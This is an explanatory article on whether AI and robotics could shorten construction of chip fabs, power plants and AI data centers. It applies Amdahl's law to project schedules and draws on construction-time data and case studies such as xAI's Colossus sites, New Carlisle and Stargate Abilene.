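# Could AI and robotics shorten the construction of chip factories, power plants and data centers?

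## The argument that AI could speed up construction

The owner of an AI system can copy it about as quickly as a network can carry the file, but running the copies takes computer chips, electricity, and buildings to house the chips and cooling equipment. These take months or years to provide, so a model may be able to do some kind of work long before there is enough hardware for it to do much of it. Researchers and AI executives disagree about how far AI itself could shorten the wait, first by taking over design and planning, and later by directing workers and running robots.

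A data center is a building or campus full of computers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips by printing and etching circuits onto silicon wafers, layer by layer. A gas power plant burns natural gas in a turbine that turns a generator, and large plants often use the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine.

### Measuring the wait

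*Lead time* is the time from the decision to build something until it produces useful output. A data center approved in January 2027 that first runs AI models in January 2029 has a lead time of 24 months. Both the start and the end can be hard to pin down. The research group Epoch AI, in *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), counts a chip factory's lead time from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for it to some point between the first chips, many of which may not work, and production at full capacity. The choice of start and end points can change the answer by years. A new leading-edge chip factory takes about three years counting construction alone, but four to five years, by Epoch AI's estimate, when permits and preparation are included.

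The *critical path* is the longest chain of steps in a project that must be done one after another. Suppose a permit takes 12 months to get, building can start only after that and takes 18 months, and a transformer ordered on the first day takes 24 months to arrive. The critical path is the permit followed by the building, which takes 30 months in total, so getting the transformer sooner would not shorten the project.

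*Latency* is how long one facility takes to build, and *throughput* is how much capacity builders finish each year. If a developer starts one data center every month and each takes 24 months, the latency is 24 months and the throughput, once the first one opens, is twelve data centers a year. Impressive growth figures for AI hardware are usually about throughput. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running page of the group's findings, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Computing power can grow that fast even if every fab takes years to build, because companies can work on many projects at once. Better chips also raise the figure without any new construction. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped rose by about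 65%, while their total computing power doubled.

The *capability-deployment gap* is the time between when an AI system can first do a kind of work and when there is enough hardware to do it at large scale. If a model can first do a bookkeeper's job in 2030, but there aren't enough chips to do most of the world's bookkeeping until 2033, the gap is three years.

AI companies would already have many digital workers before any new chip factories, power plants or data centers were built. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* (2026), an article from a career-advice charity, cites an estimate that OpenAI's chips could have run about seven million digital workers in 2025, each about as able as the company's GPT-5 model. That is many times the workforce of a large company, but small compared with the world's. The argument for faster construction starts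 from the idea that a company could assign some of these workers to shortening the time it takes to build new facilities.

### Five premises

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman describes a scenario in which people build the first million humanoid robots by conventional methods. Those robots then run the whole supply chain, from digging minerals to driving trucks, and build more robots, which build more fabs and data centers. Altman thinks robots that can do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027, but he does not estimate how long they would then take to build more robots or a fab.

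80,000 Hours argues that a chip costing about $2 an hour to run might earn $20 or even $200 an hour if it could do a knowledge worker's job. Investors would then put trillions of dollars into chip production, and AI companies would direct their AI workers to speed it up. Eventually there would be little left for AI to do without a physical body, and robots would become the better investment.

Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

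1. Lead times are a large part of the capability-deployment gap.
2. Much of a lead time consists of human thinking, coordination and labor.
3. AI and robots can do that thinking, coordination and labor faster.
4. Builders can also shorten or bypass what remains.
5. Robots can multiply fast enough to matter.

A critic might argue that construction isn't what limits AI deployment. Software improvements could provide some of the growth without new construction. 80,000 Hours reports that the number of AI copies a given stock of chips can run, at a fixed level of ability, often grows more than tenfold in a year, although larger future models could reduce that number. Money might instead be the limit. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in steps of about tenfold, checking the returns after each, rather than fund a thousandfold expansion all at once.

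Epoch AI argues, however, that lead times matter more when investors are cautious, because they must wait for each round of building to finish before they learn whether it was profitable. The group estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, and that these delays would push a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030, the date implied by the trend, to around 2035. These estimates are rough, and near the end of the same article the group uses eight months, not a year, as the baseline and accepts that four is plausible.

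One objection to the claim that lead times consist largely of thinking, coordination and labor is that much of a schedule may be spent waiting for concrete to harden, for a manufacturer to reach an order in its queue, or for an agency to rule. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei lists the "speed of the outside world" first among the things that limit intelligence, and thinks that a major project may have a minimum duration no matter how clever the people or machines in charge of it are. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote mostly about biology, but he counts hardware and materials science among the slow things. Payroll figures don't show how much labor adds to lead time, because some of the work happens during a longer wait for something else. For example, a thousand electricians who finish their work before a power plant's turbine arrives add a great deal to the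 plant's cost but nothing to its lead time.

Machines may also be unable to do some or all of the work. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that handling objects and moving around, which people find easy, have proved harder to automate than many things people find difficult. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds this concern into a model of economic growth by assuming that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. The paper calls a task a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of the task done or the value of each further unit of it also grows without limit.

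The paper assumes, rather than shows, that such physical tasks exist. A critic can make a weaker assumption if computing power is finite, because human labor can then persist merely because a task is very expensive to automate. With unlimited computing power, the paper reaches the same result by assuming an essential physical task that no amount of computation can automate. For the next few fabs and power plants, expensive automation is probably enough of an obstacle to matter. 80,000 Hours adds that law or custom might forbid robots from doing work they are able to do.

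Whether builders can shorten or bypass everything else depends partly on institutions. Amodei accepts that legal requirements, people's habits and the behavior of governments constrain even very capable AI, and that physical laws do so absolutely. He expects these limits to hold AI back at first, but he expects it to find ways around many of them over time, for example by inventing a method that makes a slow experiment unnecessary. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of his essay but treats human imperfections and current legal and institutional constraints as more binding, and so predicts slower progress. Because the two positions differ in degree, they are hard to test against each other without looking at particular permits and machines.

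The last premise, about robots multiplying, has drawn objections about timing, because robots are made in factories that themselves take time to build. 80,000 Hours expects robots and automated factories to set off an "industrial explosion" of accelerating production, but grants that its speed ultimately depends on the shortest time in which anyone can build a complete production loop of solar panels, fabs and robots. The premise could still hold, since the first robots could help build the next factory faster, and so on, but any estimate of how fast robots multiply has to include construction time.

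The premises can fail separately. If robots stay scarce for twenty years, AI might still take months off a project by producing drawings sooner and directing human crews. If lead times are only a minor part of the gap, building every facility twice as fast would barely speed up deployment.

### How large the speed-up can be

How much of a project AI reaches, and how much faster that part goes, combine in a simple formula. Let L be the lead time, f the share of the critical path that AI speeds up, and s the number of times faster those steps become. They used to take f × L and now take f × L/s. The other steps still take (1 − f) × L. The new lead time is therefore

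L × [(1 − f) + f/s]

and the speed-up, meaning the old lead time divided by the new one, is 1/[(1 − f) + f/s]. As s grows, the term f/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f). Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 used the reasoning to show how little extra processors help a program when part of it has to run in sequence.

In an invented project of 40 months, AI can speed up half of the critical path, so f = 0.5. If AI makes those steps ten times faster, they shrink from 20 months to 2, and the project takes 22 months. If it makes them a thousand times faster, the project takes 20 months and about half a day, and no further speedup of those steps can bring it below 20 months. The table gives the lead time of the same project, in months, for other values of f.

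| Share of critical path AI speeds up (f) | Twice as fast (s = 2) | Ten times as fast (s = 10) | Floor at any speed | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36 | 32.8 | 32 | 1.25× |
| 0.5 | 30 | 22 | 20 | 2× |
| 0.8 | 24 | 11.2 | 8 | 5× |
| 0.95 | 21 | 5.8 | 2 | 20× |

With f at 0.5 and s at 10, making the AI infinitely fast saves another 2 months. Keeping its speed where it is and raising f to 0.8 saves almost 11. Past a modest level of ability, then, how much of the schedule AI can touch matters far more than how brilliant it is at the part it touches. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) makes the same point about AI that writes chip designs. If drafting takes a fifth of the total time, an AI that drafts twenty times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235, and no drafting speed gets the factor above 1.25. (The fifth is an illustration; nobody measured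 it.)

Once AI has sped up the other steps, the project's length depends most on the slowest step that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose the fixed 20 months in the invented example consist of a 14-month wait for a turbine followed by a 6-month wait for a grid connection. After the tenfold speed-up, these waits take up 20 of the remaining 22 months. Doubling the AI's speed again would save one month, while halving the turbine wait would save seven. If the two waits ran at the same time, the project would still take at least 14 months because of the turbine, and a faster grid connection would save no time.

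*Between Spark and Silicon* warns that real workflows are not serial, and that the formula can overestimate the speedup when chains of tasks run in parallel. In the earlier example of the permit and the transformer, cutting the building work from 18 months to 8 shortens that chain to 20 months, but the transformer still takes 24. The project therefore finishes 6 months sooner, not 10.

The formula can also be too strict, because it treats f as fixed. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that the accelerated share changes once AI speeds up other stages too. When each step has its own share and its own speed-up, the new lead time is L × (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …), with the shares adding up to 1. If half of the 40-month project goes ten times faster and the other half twice as fast, it takes 2 + 10 = 12 months, well below the supposed floor of 20. Builders can also take a step out of the sequence.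 Epoch AI mentions developers who apply for permits before they have funding, which shortens the wait after the money arrives even if the agency works no faster.

None of this limits throughput in the same way. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to people working with AI agents, treating human thinking about unfamiliar problems as the part that extra agents cannot speed up. It contrasts this with Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl, under which extra processors can take on more problems in the same time instead of finishing one sooner. A developer with ten times as many planners and crews could start ten 40-month projects together and open ten facilities in month 40. Throughput would be ten times higher, but each project would still take 40 months, and ten projects that need turbines from one manufacturer might spend much of that time waiting in the same queue.

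Developers already build very large data centers partly this way, in phases of several buildings at a time. But Epoch AI suggests that extra workers might not let them build every phase at once, because a developer may want to see the first buildings run properly before committing to the rest.

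## How long data centers, fabs and power plants take today

To use the formula, a planner has to know how much of a project's time each stage takes. Data centers, fabs and power plants go through much the same stages. The developer finds a site and applies for permits, engineers design the facility, and buyers order the machines that take longest to arrive. Crews then put up the building and install the equipment. During *commissioning*, engineers test and adjust the finished facility until it works as designed. Fabs also have a *yield ramp*, in which engineers raise the share of chips that work.

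Few published durations cover the whole project. Many start when earth-moving begins, which outsiders can see, so they leave out the site search, the permit applications and much of the design. They may end when the first server is switched on, when the first test wafer is made or when full production begins.

### Data centers

Developers seldom publish detailed construction schedules, so Epoch AI works them out from satellite images, permits and company statements. It starts its count when an image or a local permit first shows land clearing or construction. It normally assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after crews finish the roof, the typical time needed to fit out the interior, install server racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't there by then, Epoch AI doesn't count the building as operating until it has evidence of both. The count ends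 on the earliest date when the whole campus can draw at least 1 gigawatt (GW), about as much electricity as a million American homes use.

Estimating a data center's power is harder than spotting its roof. Epoch AI's researchers often identify the chillers and cooling towers around a building, estimate how much heat these could remove, and use that to estimate how much electricity the site could use. The real cooling capacity can be twice or half their estimate, depending on fan speed, although the estimates were almost exact in the two cases where the researchers knew the true capacity. When they know the number and type of chips at a site, they instead multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip, which is more reliable.

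The result is an estimate of *IT power*, the power that the computing hardware can draw. *Facility power* also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* calculates facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

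Epoch AI reported in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. No AI data center had yet reached 1 GW, so all of these durations ended on projected dates. The one-year figure was a projection by Elon Musk's company xAI for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis. Epoch AI expected five sites to reach 1 GW during 2026. Its latest IT power estimates, converted with the factors above, indicate that three of them had done so by early November 2026, all later than projected.

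| Site | Construction began | Epoch AI's 2025 projection for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW of facility power | Months from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25½ |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 15½ |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | April–June 2024 | July 2026 | By 1 November 2026 | 28–31 |
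| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | April 2023 | March 2026 (borderline) | No, about 0.8–0.9 GW | – |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | – | May 2026 | No, about 0.8–0.9 GW | – |

New Carlisle's IT power rose from 626 to 910 megawatts (MW) in March, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, bringing its facility power to about 1.1 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that IT power at that site rose from 490 to 946 MW in June. This estimate is better supported than most because a stock-market filing by SpaceX gives the number of processors and their power use. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* separately counts about 1.3 GW of generating capacity at the site.

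Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates Abilene's IT power on 1 November at 824 MW, or roughly 1.15 GW in all. Epoch AI had already moved the date for the last two of the site's eight buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. The same entry shows that such estimates can be imprecise. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's current capacity at 0.6 GW. Five days later, Epoch AI halved that figure after a post by Oracle implied that much less was running.

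The two sites that fell short of a gigawatt did so for different reasons. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists the Georgia campus at 636 MW of IT power and projects no further growth, so it will stay below a gigawatt unless Microsoft's plans change. Prometheus is still growing. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* listed it at 471 MW in October, a figure Epoch AI has since raised to 676 MW. Part of its shortfall exists because Epoch AI stopped counting five older data centers and a tent building as part of the site in April.

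Delays of two to four months are short compared with the projects themselves, but Epoch AI made these projections only two to eight months ahead. xAI's planned 12 months became more than 15. The month in which each site reached a gigawatt is also uncertain. The estimate of 1.1 GW for New Carlisle in March has an error factor of 1.4, so the true figure could have been anything from 0.8 to 1.5 GW. Epoch AI lists New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt, but the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to the industry newsletter *Data Centers 2026*.

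According to New Carlisle's log, crews began clearing the northern part of the site in February 2024 and the southern part in June. The first seven buildings were running by June 2025, 16 months after clearing began. Nine months later, sixteen were running and the campus had passed a gigawatt. Much of the work overlapped. In September 2025, with the first seven buildings running, crews were installing generators at the next eight and putting up two more to the north. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that buying chips takes about half a year, so a developer can also do that during construction.

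Work after the roof was complete took longer at New Carlisle than the usual 150 days. Epoch AI judged Building 11 to be operational about seven months after its roof was complete, and Building 16 after six. It allowed nine months for Buildings 17 and 18, partly for commissioning and partly because their cooling units were unfinished. Epoch AI inferred these dates, since satellite images can't show whether a server is on. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which is some confirmation for the first seven buildings because they would hold close to that number.

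Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. That is true of New Carlisle's first buildings, but Fairwater Atlanta took 30 months to get its first two buildings running. Colossus 2 had its first 239 MW of IT power in less than eight months, though xAI started with an existing building. These times exclude the period before land clearing, when a developer looks for a site, applies for permits and arranges a power supply.

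Sources can disagree about when work on a single site started and when it finished. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction at New Carlisle to September 2024, seven months after Epoch AI's first sign of land clearing. Counted from September, the campus took about 18 months to reach a gigawatt, not 25. In June 2026 Microsoft announced that its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin was "fully operational ahead of schedule", as reported in W.Media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). A month later, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* listed the site at 369 MW of IT power out of a planned 2,263 MW, so Microsoft presumably meant the first phase.

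Epoch AI doesn't expect the next round of sites, which are larger, to go up any faster. Five of the other Stargate campuses, with 1.2 to 2.2 GW of facility power each, began construction between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Epoch projects that developers will finish all five in the last quarter of 2028, after about three years of construction each. At New Carlisle, it assumes that Buildings 19 to 32 will take 22 months from early foundations to operation, as the first sixteen did. The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Developers have achieved that growth by building more at once, and there is little sign so far that a big campus takes less time.

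### Fabs

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or a little over 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 654 days in Taiwan and 736 in the Americas.

Most fabs in the Americas are in the United States, where construction slowed. The 55 American fabs of the 1990s took 665 days on average, and the 22 of the 2010s took 918, or about 30 months. Taiwan's average for the 2010s was 642 days. VerWey counted only new sites, so these averages leave out the many cases in which a chipmaker extends an existing fab.

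The engineering company Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 fabs, gives figures that include the earlier stages. Semiconductor Digest reported a talk by one of its executives, Herbert Blaschitz, who said that a fab takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, from permits and design to the point where it can start producing wafers. He also showed a very large fab that went up in Taiwan in about 20 months. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* breaks Exyte's totals into stages, in months:

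| Region | Permits and design | Month construction starts | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14–20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 6 | 13 | 19 |

In every region, construction starts at the low end of the range for permits and design. This suggests that engineers keep working on the drawings for six to eight months after crews start work. Only the permitting and design months before construction starts add to the total.

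In Exyte's figures, building a fab takes 19 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan, with 8 of those months falling before construction and 11 during it. Most of the gap therefore arises during construction, although people often attribute it to permits. Taiwanese crews work around the clock. Blaschitz also attributes much of the difference to experience, since builders in Taiwan make fabs so regularly that their drawings can leave out about half of what Western ones contain.

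VerWey's 736 days is shorter than Exyte's 38 months because VerWey starts counting at construction, while Exyte starts at permits and design. Without its first 14 months, Exyte's American schedule is 24 months long, which is close to VerWey's figure and about half a year shorter than the 918 days that American fabs took in the 2010s.

VerWey puts construction in Taiwan at more than 21 months, while Exyte puts it at 13. Different starting points don't explain the gap, because even Exyte's total with permits and design is shorter than VerWey's construction time alone. The two counts may end at different moments. Exyte stops counting when a fab is able to start wafers, and a chipmaker may need some months after that before it reports production. VerWey also averaged thirty years of projects, whereas Blaschitz may have been describing what a good builder can do now. VerWey's figures are the safer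 guide to how long construction has usually taken, because Exyte's come from a contractor's talk without a published sample.

The word "production" covers several stages. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, a study of the world's chip-making capacity, counts a fab as under construction while crews are still installing machines, and as in production from its "first silicon", the trial wafers that engineers run to check the whole process. A construction time measured to first silicon therefore leaves out the entire yield ramp.

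A typical big fab has about 2,000 machines to install, according to Blaschitz, and each needs around 50 connections for power, gases, water and so on, or about 100,000 in total. He estimates that the whole construction effort takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, which would keep roughly 7,000 to 10,000 people busy full-time if it all fell within the 24 months of an American schedule. By comparison, Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

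The best available clue to how long the last stages take is Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that a chipmaker needs about two years to re-equip an existing fab and reach a high yield. New machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. That leaves 6 to 12 months for installation and the ramp to a high yield, in a fab whose staff already know how to run it. A new fab with new staff may well need longer.

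Planned construction times for current projects are similar to the older averages. The group puts the expected construction time for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's fab in Arizona at about three years, longer than the American average for the 2010s. The industry association SEMI expected companies to start building 18 fabs worldwide in 2025 and to begin operating most of them in 2026 or 2027.

### Power plants

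The largest American power plants, those of 100 to 1,000 MW, have taken 2 to 6 years to build, according to Epoch AI. It expects new plants for AI to take 2 to 3 years, because strong demand may overcome some of the obstacles that slowed earlier ones. Epoch AI doesn't break this range down by type of plant, so it is little help to a developer choosing between a gas plant, a solar farm with batteries and a nuclear reactor.

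Even so, with build times in this range, waiting for power can delay a data center. If a developer started a campus like New Carlisle on the same day as a power plant that takes six years to build, and had no other source of electricity, the campus would be ready to use a gigawatt after about two years. Most of it would then stand idle for nearly four more.

Data center developers like gas partly because they can build gas plants fairly quickly. Abilene's developer chose to start with on-site gas turbines and connect to the grid later. At Colossus 2, satellite images from September 2025 show several turbines in place but not fully connected. They appeared to be connected by mid-October, less than eight months after land clearing began. By June 2026 the site had enough generating equipment for about 900 MW of IT power. xAI added these turbines in batches, so the first could supply power long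 before the last arrived. A large plant that also has a steam turbine needs more equipment, and its builders can't finish it in such small steps.

Two Stargate campuses give a rough upper limit on construction time for larger gas projects. Developers plan to power the campuses, which will use about 2 GW each, with their own gas plants in Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Construction at both began in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI projects completion in late 2028. On that schedule, the gas plants will take at most about three years to build alongside the data centers. They could be late, and permitting and turbine orders may have started well before construction.

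### Lead times by scale of investment

The more an AI company wants to spend on computing power, the slower the things it has to wait for. With a few million dollars it can rent chips that are already running. With hundreds of billions it may need a fab that nobody has started building. Epoch AI's 2025 estimates go up this scale step by step:

| What the company has to wait for | Investment in computing power | Lead time (years) |
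|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade of an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

The half-year estimate for buying chips is based on delivery times of tens of weeks. Meta, for example, needed six months to add 10,000 chips to one of its research clusters. The group says an ordinary new data center typically takes one to two years, although xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. The group is less sure about very large data centers because developers can put up several buildings at once. It gives 2 to 3 years for these in the table but 1 to 3 in its explanation.

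The sites that reached a gigawatt in 2026 are a first test of that row. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had each cost about $35 billion by then, slightly more than the top of the range. They took about 2.1 and 1.3 years, respectively, from land clearing to reach a gigawatt. With some months added for planning, New Carlisle would fall within the estimate of 2 to 3 years, and Colossus 2 would be below or near the bottom of it. Abilene took about two and a half years, although its developer had planned on two.

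Some projected dates for the biggest sites have moved earlier and others later. In 2025 Epoch AI cited Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana as an example of a four- to five-year lead time, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now projects 1,632 MW of IT power there in the first quarter of 2028. The projected completion of Fairwater Wisconsin has slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

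Epoch AI's estimate for a new fab is 10 to 22 months longer than Exyte's 38 months, mainly because it starts when investors commit and can extend into the yield ramp, while Exyte's covers neither.

A company that needs several of these facilities can build them at the same time, so it waits only as long as the slowest one takes. Suppose it orders a fab in January 2027 that will take five years, and it also wants a data center that will take two. It can start the data center as late as January 2030 and still have both ready in January 2032. Building the data center in one year instead of two wouldn't provide computing power any sooner, unless the company could get chips from an existing fab.

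## How much faster money and urgency can build

*Crashing a schedule* means paying more to finish a project sooner. Without advanced AI, a builder can add a night shift, pay a supplier for priority, or start the foundations before engineers finish the drawings, at the risk of having to redo some of the work.

Crashing a task shortens the project only if the task is on the critical path. In the earlier example of the permit and the transformer, extra shifts could cut the project from 30 months to 24 but no further, because the transformer takes 24 months to arrive. Each month saved also usually costs more than the one before, since managers use the cheapest methods first. They should stop when saving another month would cost more than it is worth.

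An estimate of what AI adds should therefore start from the fastest schedule that money and urgency can already achieve. Suppose a data center normally takes 24 months, a developer in a hurry could build it in 12, and an AI-run project takes 9. Money and urgency could have saved 12 of the 15 months without AI, which leaves 3 to credit to AI. AI might deserve more credit if it made the 12-month schedule cheaper or let ordinary builders work as fast as the best ones. Epoch AI notes that there is little evidence on how much time extra spending saves, so most of what is known comes from a few unusually fast projects.

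### What a month of delay costs

AI companies have a strong reason to pay for speed, because their chips lose value even when idle. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity at about $50 billion. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that chips make up 60–70% of a data center's cost and that owners write them off over three years, because newer chips make them obsolete. As a rough calculation, at 65% the chips cost $32.5 billion and lose about $0.9 billion in value each month. If the chips arrive on time and the building is a month late, the owner loses that $0.9 billion without getting any use from them.

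The three-year write-off is disputed. With a five-year write-off, the loss would be about $0.54 billion a month. Dylan Patel thinks even five years may be too short, since better AI models can make an old chip more useful. He reports that some AI companies have agreed to rent Nvidia's H100 chips for two to three more years at up to $2.40 an hour, when each chip costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run.

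Delay would still be expensive if the chips depreciated more slowly, because the owner would lose rent. The same interview gives a rental price of $10–13 billion a year for a gigawatt, or $0.8–1.1 billion a month. Lost rent and depreciation are two ways to measure the same loss, so they shouldn't be added together. A developer can reduce the loss by sending the chips to another site or postponing their delivery.

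At these prices, a faster source of power can be worth buying even if it is expensive. Efficient gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt to build, and Dylan Patel thinks data centers could afford alternatives that cost up to $3,500. For a gigawatt, the difference is $2 billion. Ignoring fuel and spare capacity, the more expensive equipment pays for itself if it arrives a little over two months sooner. Labor is also cheap compared with idle chips. Patel says developers can house workers at a remote site for three to twelve months and pay them very well.

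### Colossus

In September 2024, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had brought 100,000 H100 chips online in Memphis, Tennessee. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote (quoted in Hetzner 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*). Satellite images roughly support this. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April, when a new road appeared on the site, and the arrival of all 100,000 chips to 2 September, 131 days later. Hetzner writes that xAI chose the site only in June, but June may be when the deal became public.

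Epoch AI estimates that the first 25,000 chips were running by 11 August. Lockwood describes four halls of 25,000 chips each, and mentions rumors that xAI didn't design them to run as a single system. Musk's "100,000 online" may therefore have meant four large clusters in one building.

xAI didn't have to put up that building. Contractors had quoted 18 to 24 months for a new data center, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, an article on an equipment vendor's blog. Musk's company instead took over a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. Gresham Smith's *Designing xAI’s First Supercomputer Facility*, a page by the firm that designed the conversion, gives the factory's size as 785,000 square feet, or about 73,000 square meters.

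Hetzner reports that xAI also avoided waiting for some of its chips by taking ones that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, another company Musk runs. Once the building was ready, crews deployed the chips in 19 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. City officials also helped by agreeing to the project quickly, although the mayor told NPR that xAI would pay its property taxes in full (Michigan Public, 2024).

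The factory came with far too little electricity. Introl puts its initial supply at 15 megawatts (MW), while Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware alone could draw 139 MW by September. The regional power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority, approved more than 100 MW, but the equipment to deliver a full supply took longer. By March 2025, crews had almost connected a second substation. A third looked finished that September, but satellite images did not show cables connecting it to the building until February 2026.

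xAI filled the gap with gas turbines that somebody else had already bought. SemiAnalysis reports that it rented them from specialist companies in order to deploy faster than its rivals, and counts about 240 MW of rented turbines at the first Colossus site. The turbine permit that Epoch AI lists for the site dates from July 2025, ten months after Musk's announcement. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, appealed it.

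The 122 days therefore cover the time xAI took to convert an empty factory and fill it with chips. They exclude the years others spent building the factory and making the turbines, and they ended before xAI had a full grid supply.

By one of two accounts, even the next phase at the same site took longer. xAI says it doubled the number of chips to about 200,000 in another 92 days, as reported in Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. Epoch AI dates that total to 17 February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000. The dates may differ because xAI counted chips when it installed them and Epoch AI counted them when they were running.

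### Colossus 2

xAI repeated much of this method at Colossus 2, which took over 15 months to reach a gigawatt, ten months less than Amazon's New Carlisle campus. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, claims a much shorter time for the first phase. According to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*, its stock-market filing gives 91 days for the first group of chips, against an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data center on an empty site. Epoch AI has 233 days between the start of land clearing and the satellite image that it matches to the same chips. If SpaceX's count ended around the date of that image, it began in July 2025, almost five months after crews started clearing land.

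Expectations for the full gigawatt were also too optimistic. In 2025 SemiAnalysis thought xAI might get there three months after reaching 200 MW, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. In January 2026 Musk announced that the site had reached a gigawatt, but Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. xAI reached a gigawatt in June. Construction did speed up, from about 31 MW of IT power a month before October to about 90 MW a month between October and June.

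Colossus 2 depends even more on temporary power than the first site did. xAI put its turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch AI suggests may have been to get faster approval. Cleanview counted about 59 there in May 2026. Mississippi's environmental regulator exempts the turbines from permitting for up to a year because they sit on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that they are stationary under federal law, since they can't move under their own power. In March 2026 the regulator issued a permit for 41 permanent generators, and the group has appealed the permit. xAI hadn't installed any of these generators by mid-May.

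Some of this speed may have come from legal risks that other developers would avoid. The Decoder reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency found that xAI was running turbines in violation of federal law, and that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, has sued over nearly 30 of them. SpaceX still plans to spend $2 billion on mobile turbines over three years.

Building quickly may not have made Colossus 2 more expensive. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes a draft in which SpaceX put the cost of building for the first two groups of chips at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX removed the figure before publishing the filing. The figure must exclude the chips themselves, because Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site, chips included, works out at about $38 million per megawatt. Reusing a building saves money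 as well as time, and the rented turbines may have been counted as a running cost instead of a construction cost. The figure is therefore weak evidence that a developer starting from bare land could build as fast without paying extra.

### Car factories and Amazon's data centers

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) look at car plants because assembling cars resembles assembling humanoid robots. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. To do that, Tesla must have ordered and begun installing machines while crews were still working on the building. It already made the same car in California, so it had a design and a production process to copy, and the Shanghai government backed the project. The 8 months exclude the negotiations and design work before groundbreaking and the time from trial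 cars to full production.

Location seems to have mattered as much as urgency. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, or 6 to 9 when demand is huge and cost is not a constraint. Equivalent projects elsewhere typically take two years or more. On these figures, building in China at the usual pace saves about a year, and rushing the work there saves only a few more months.

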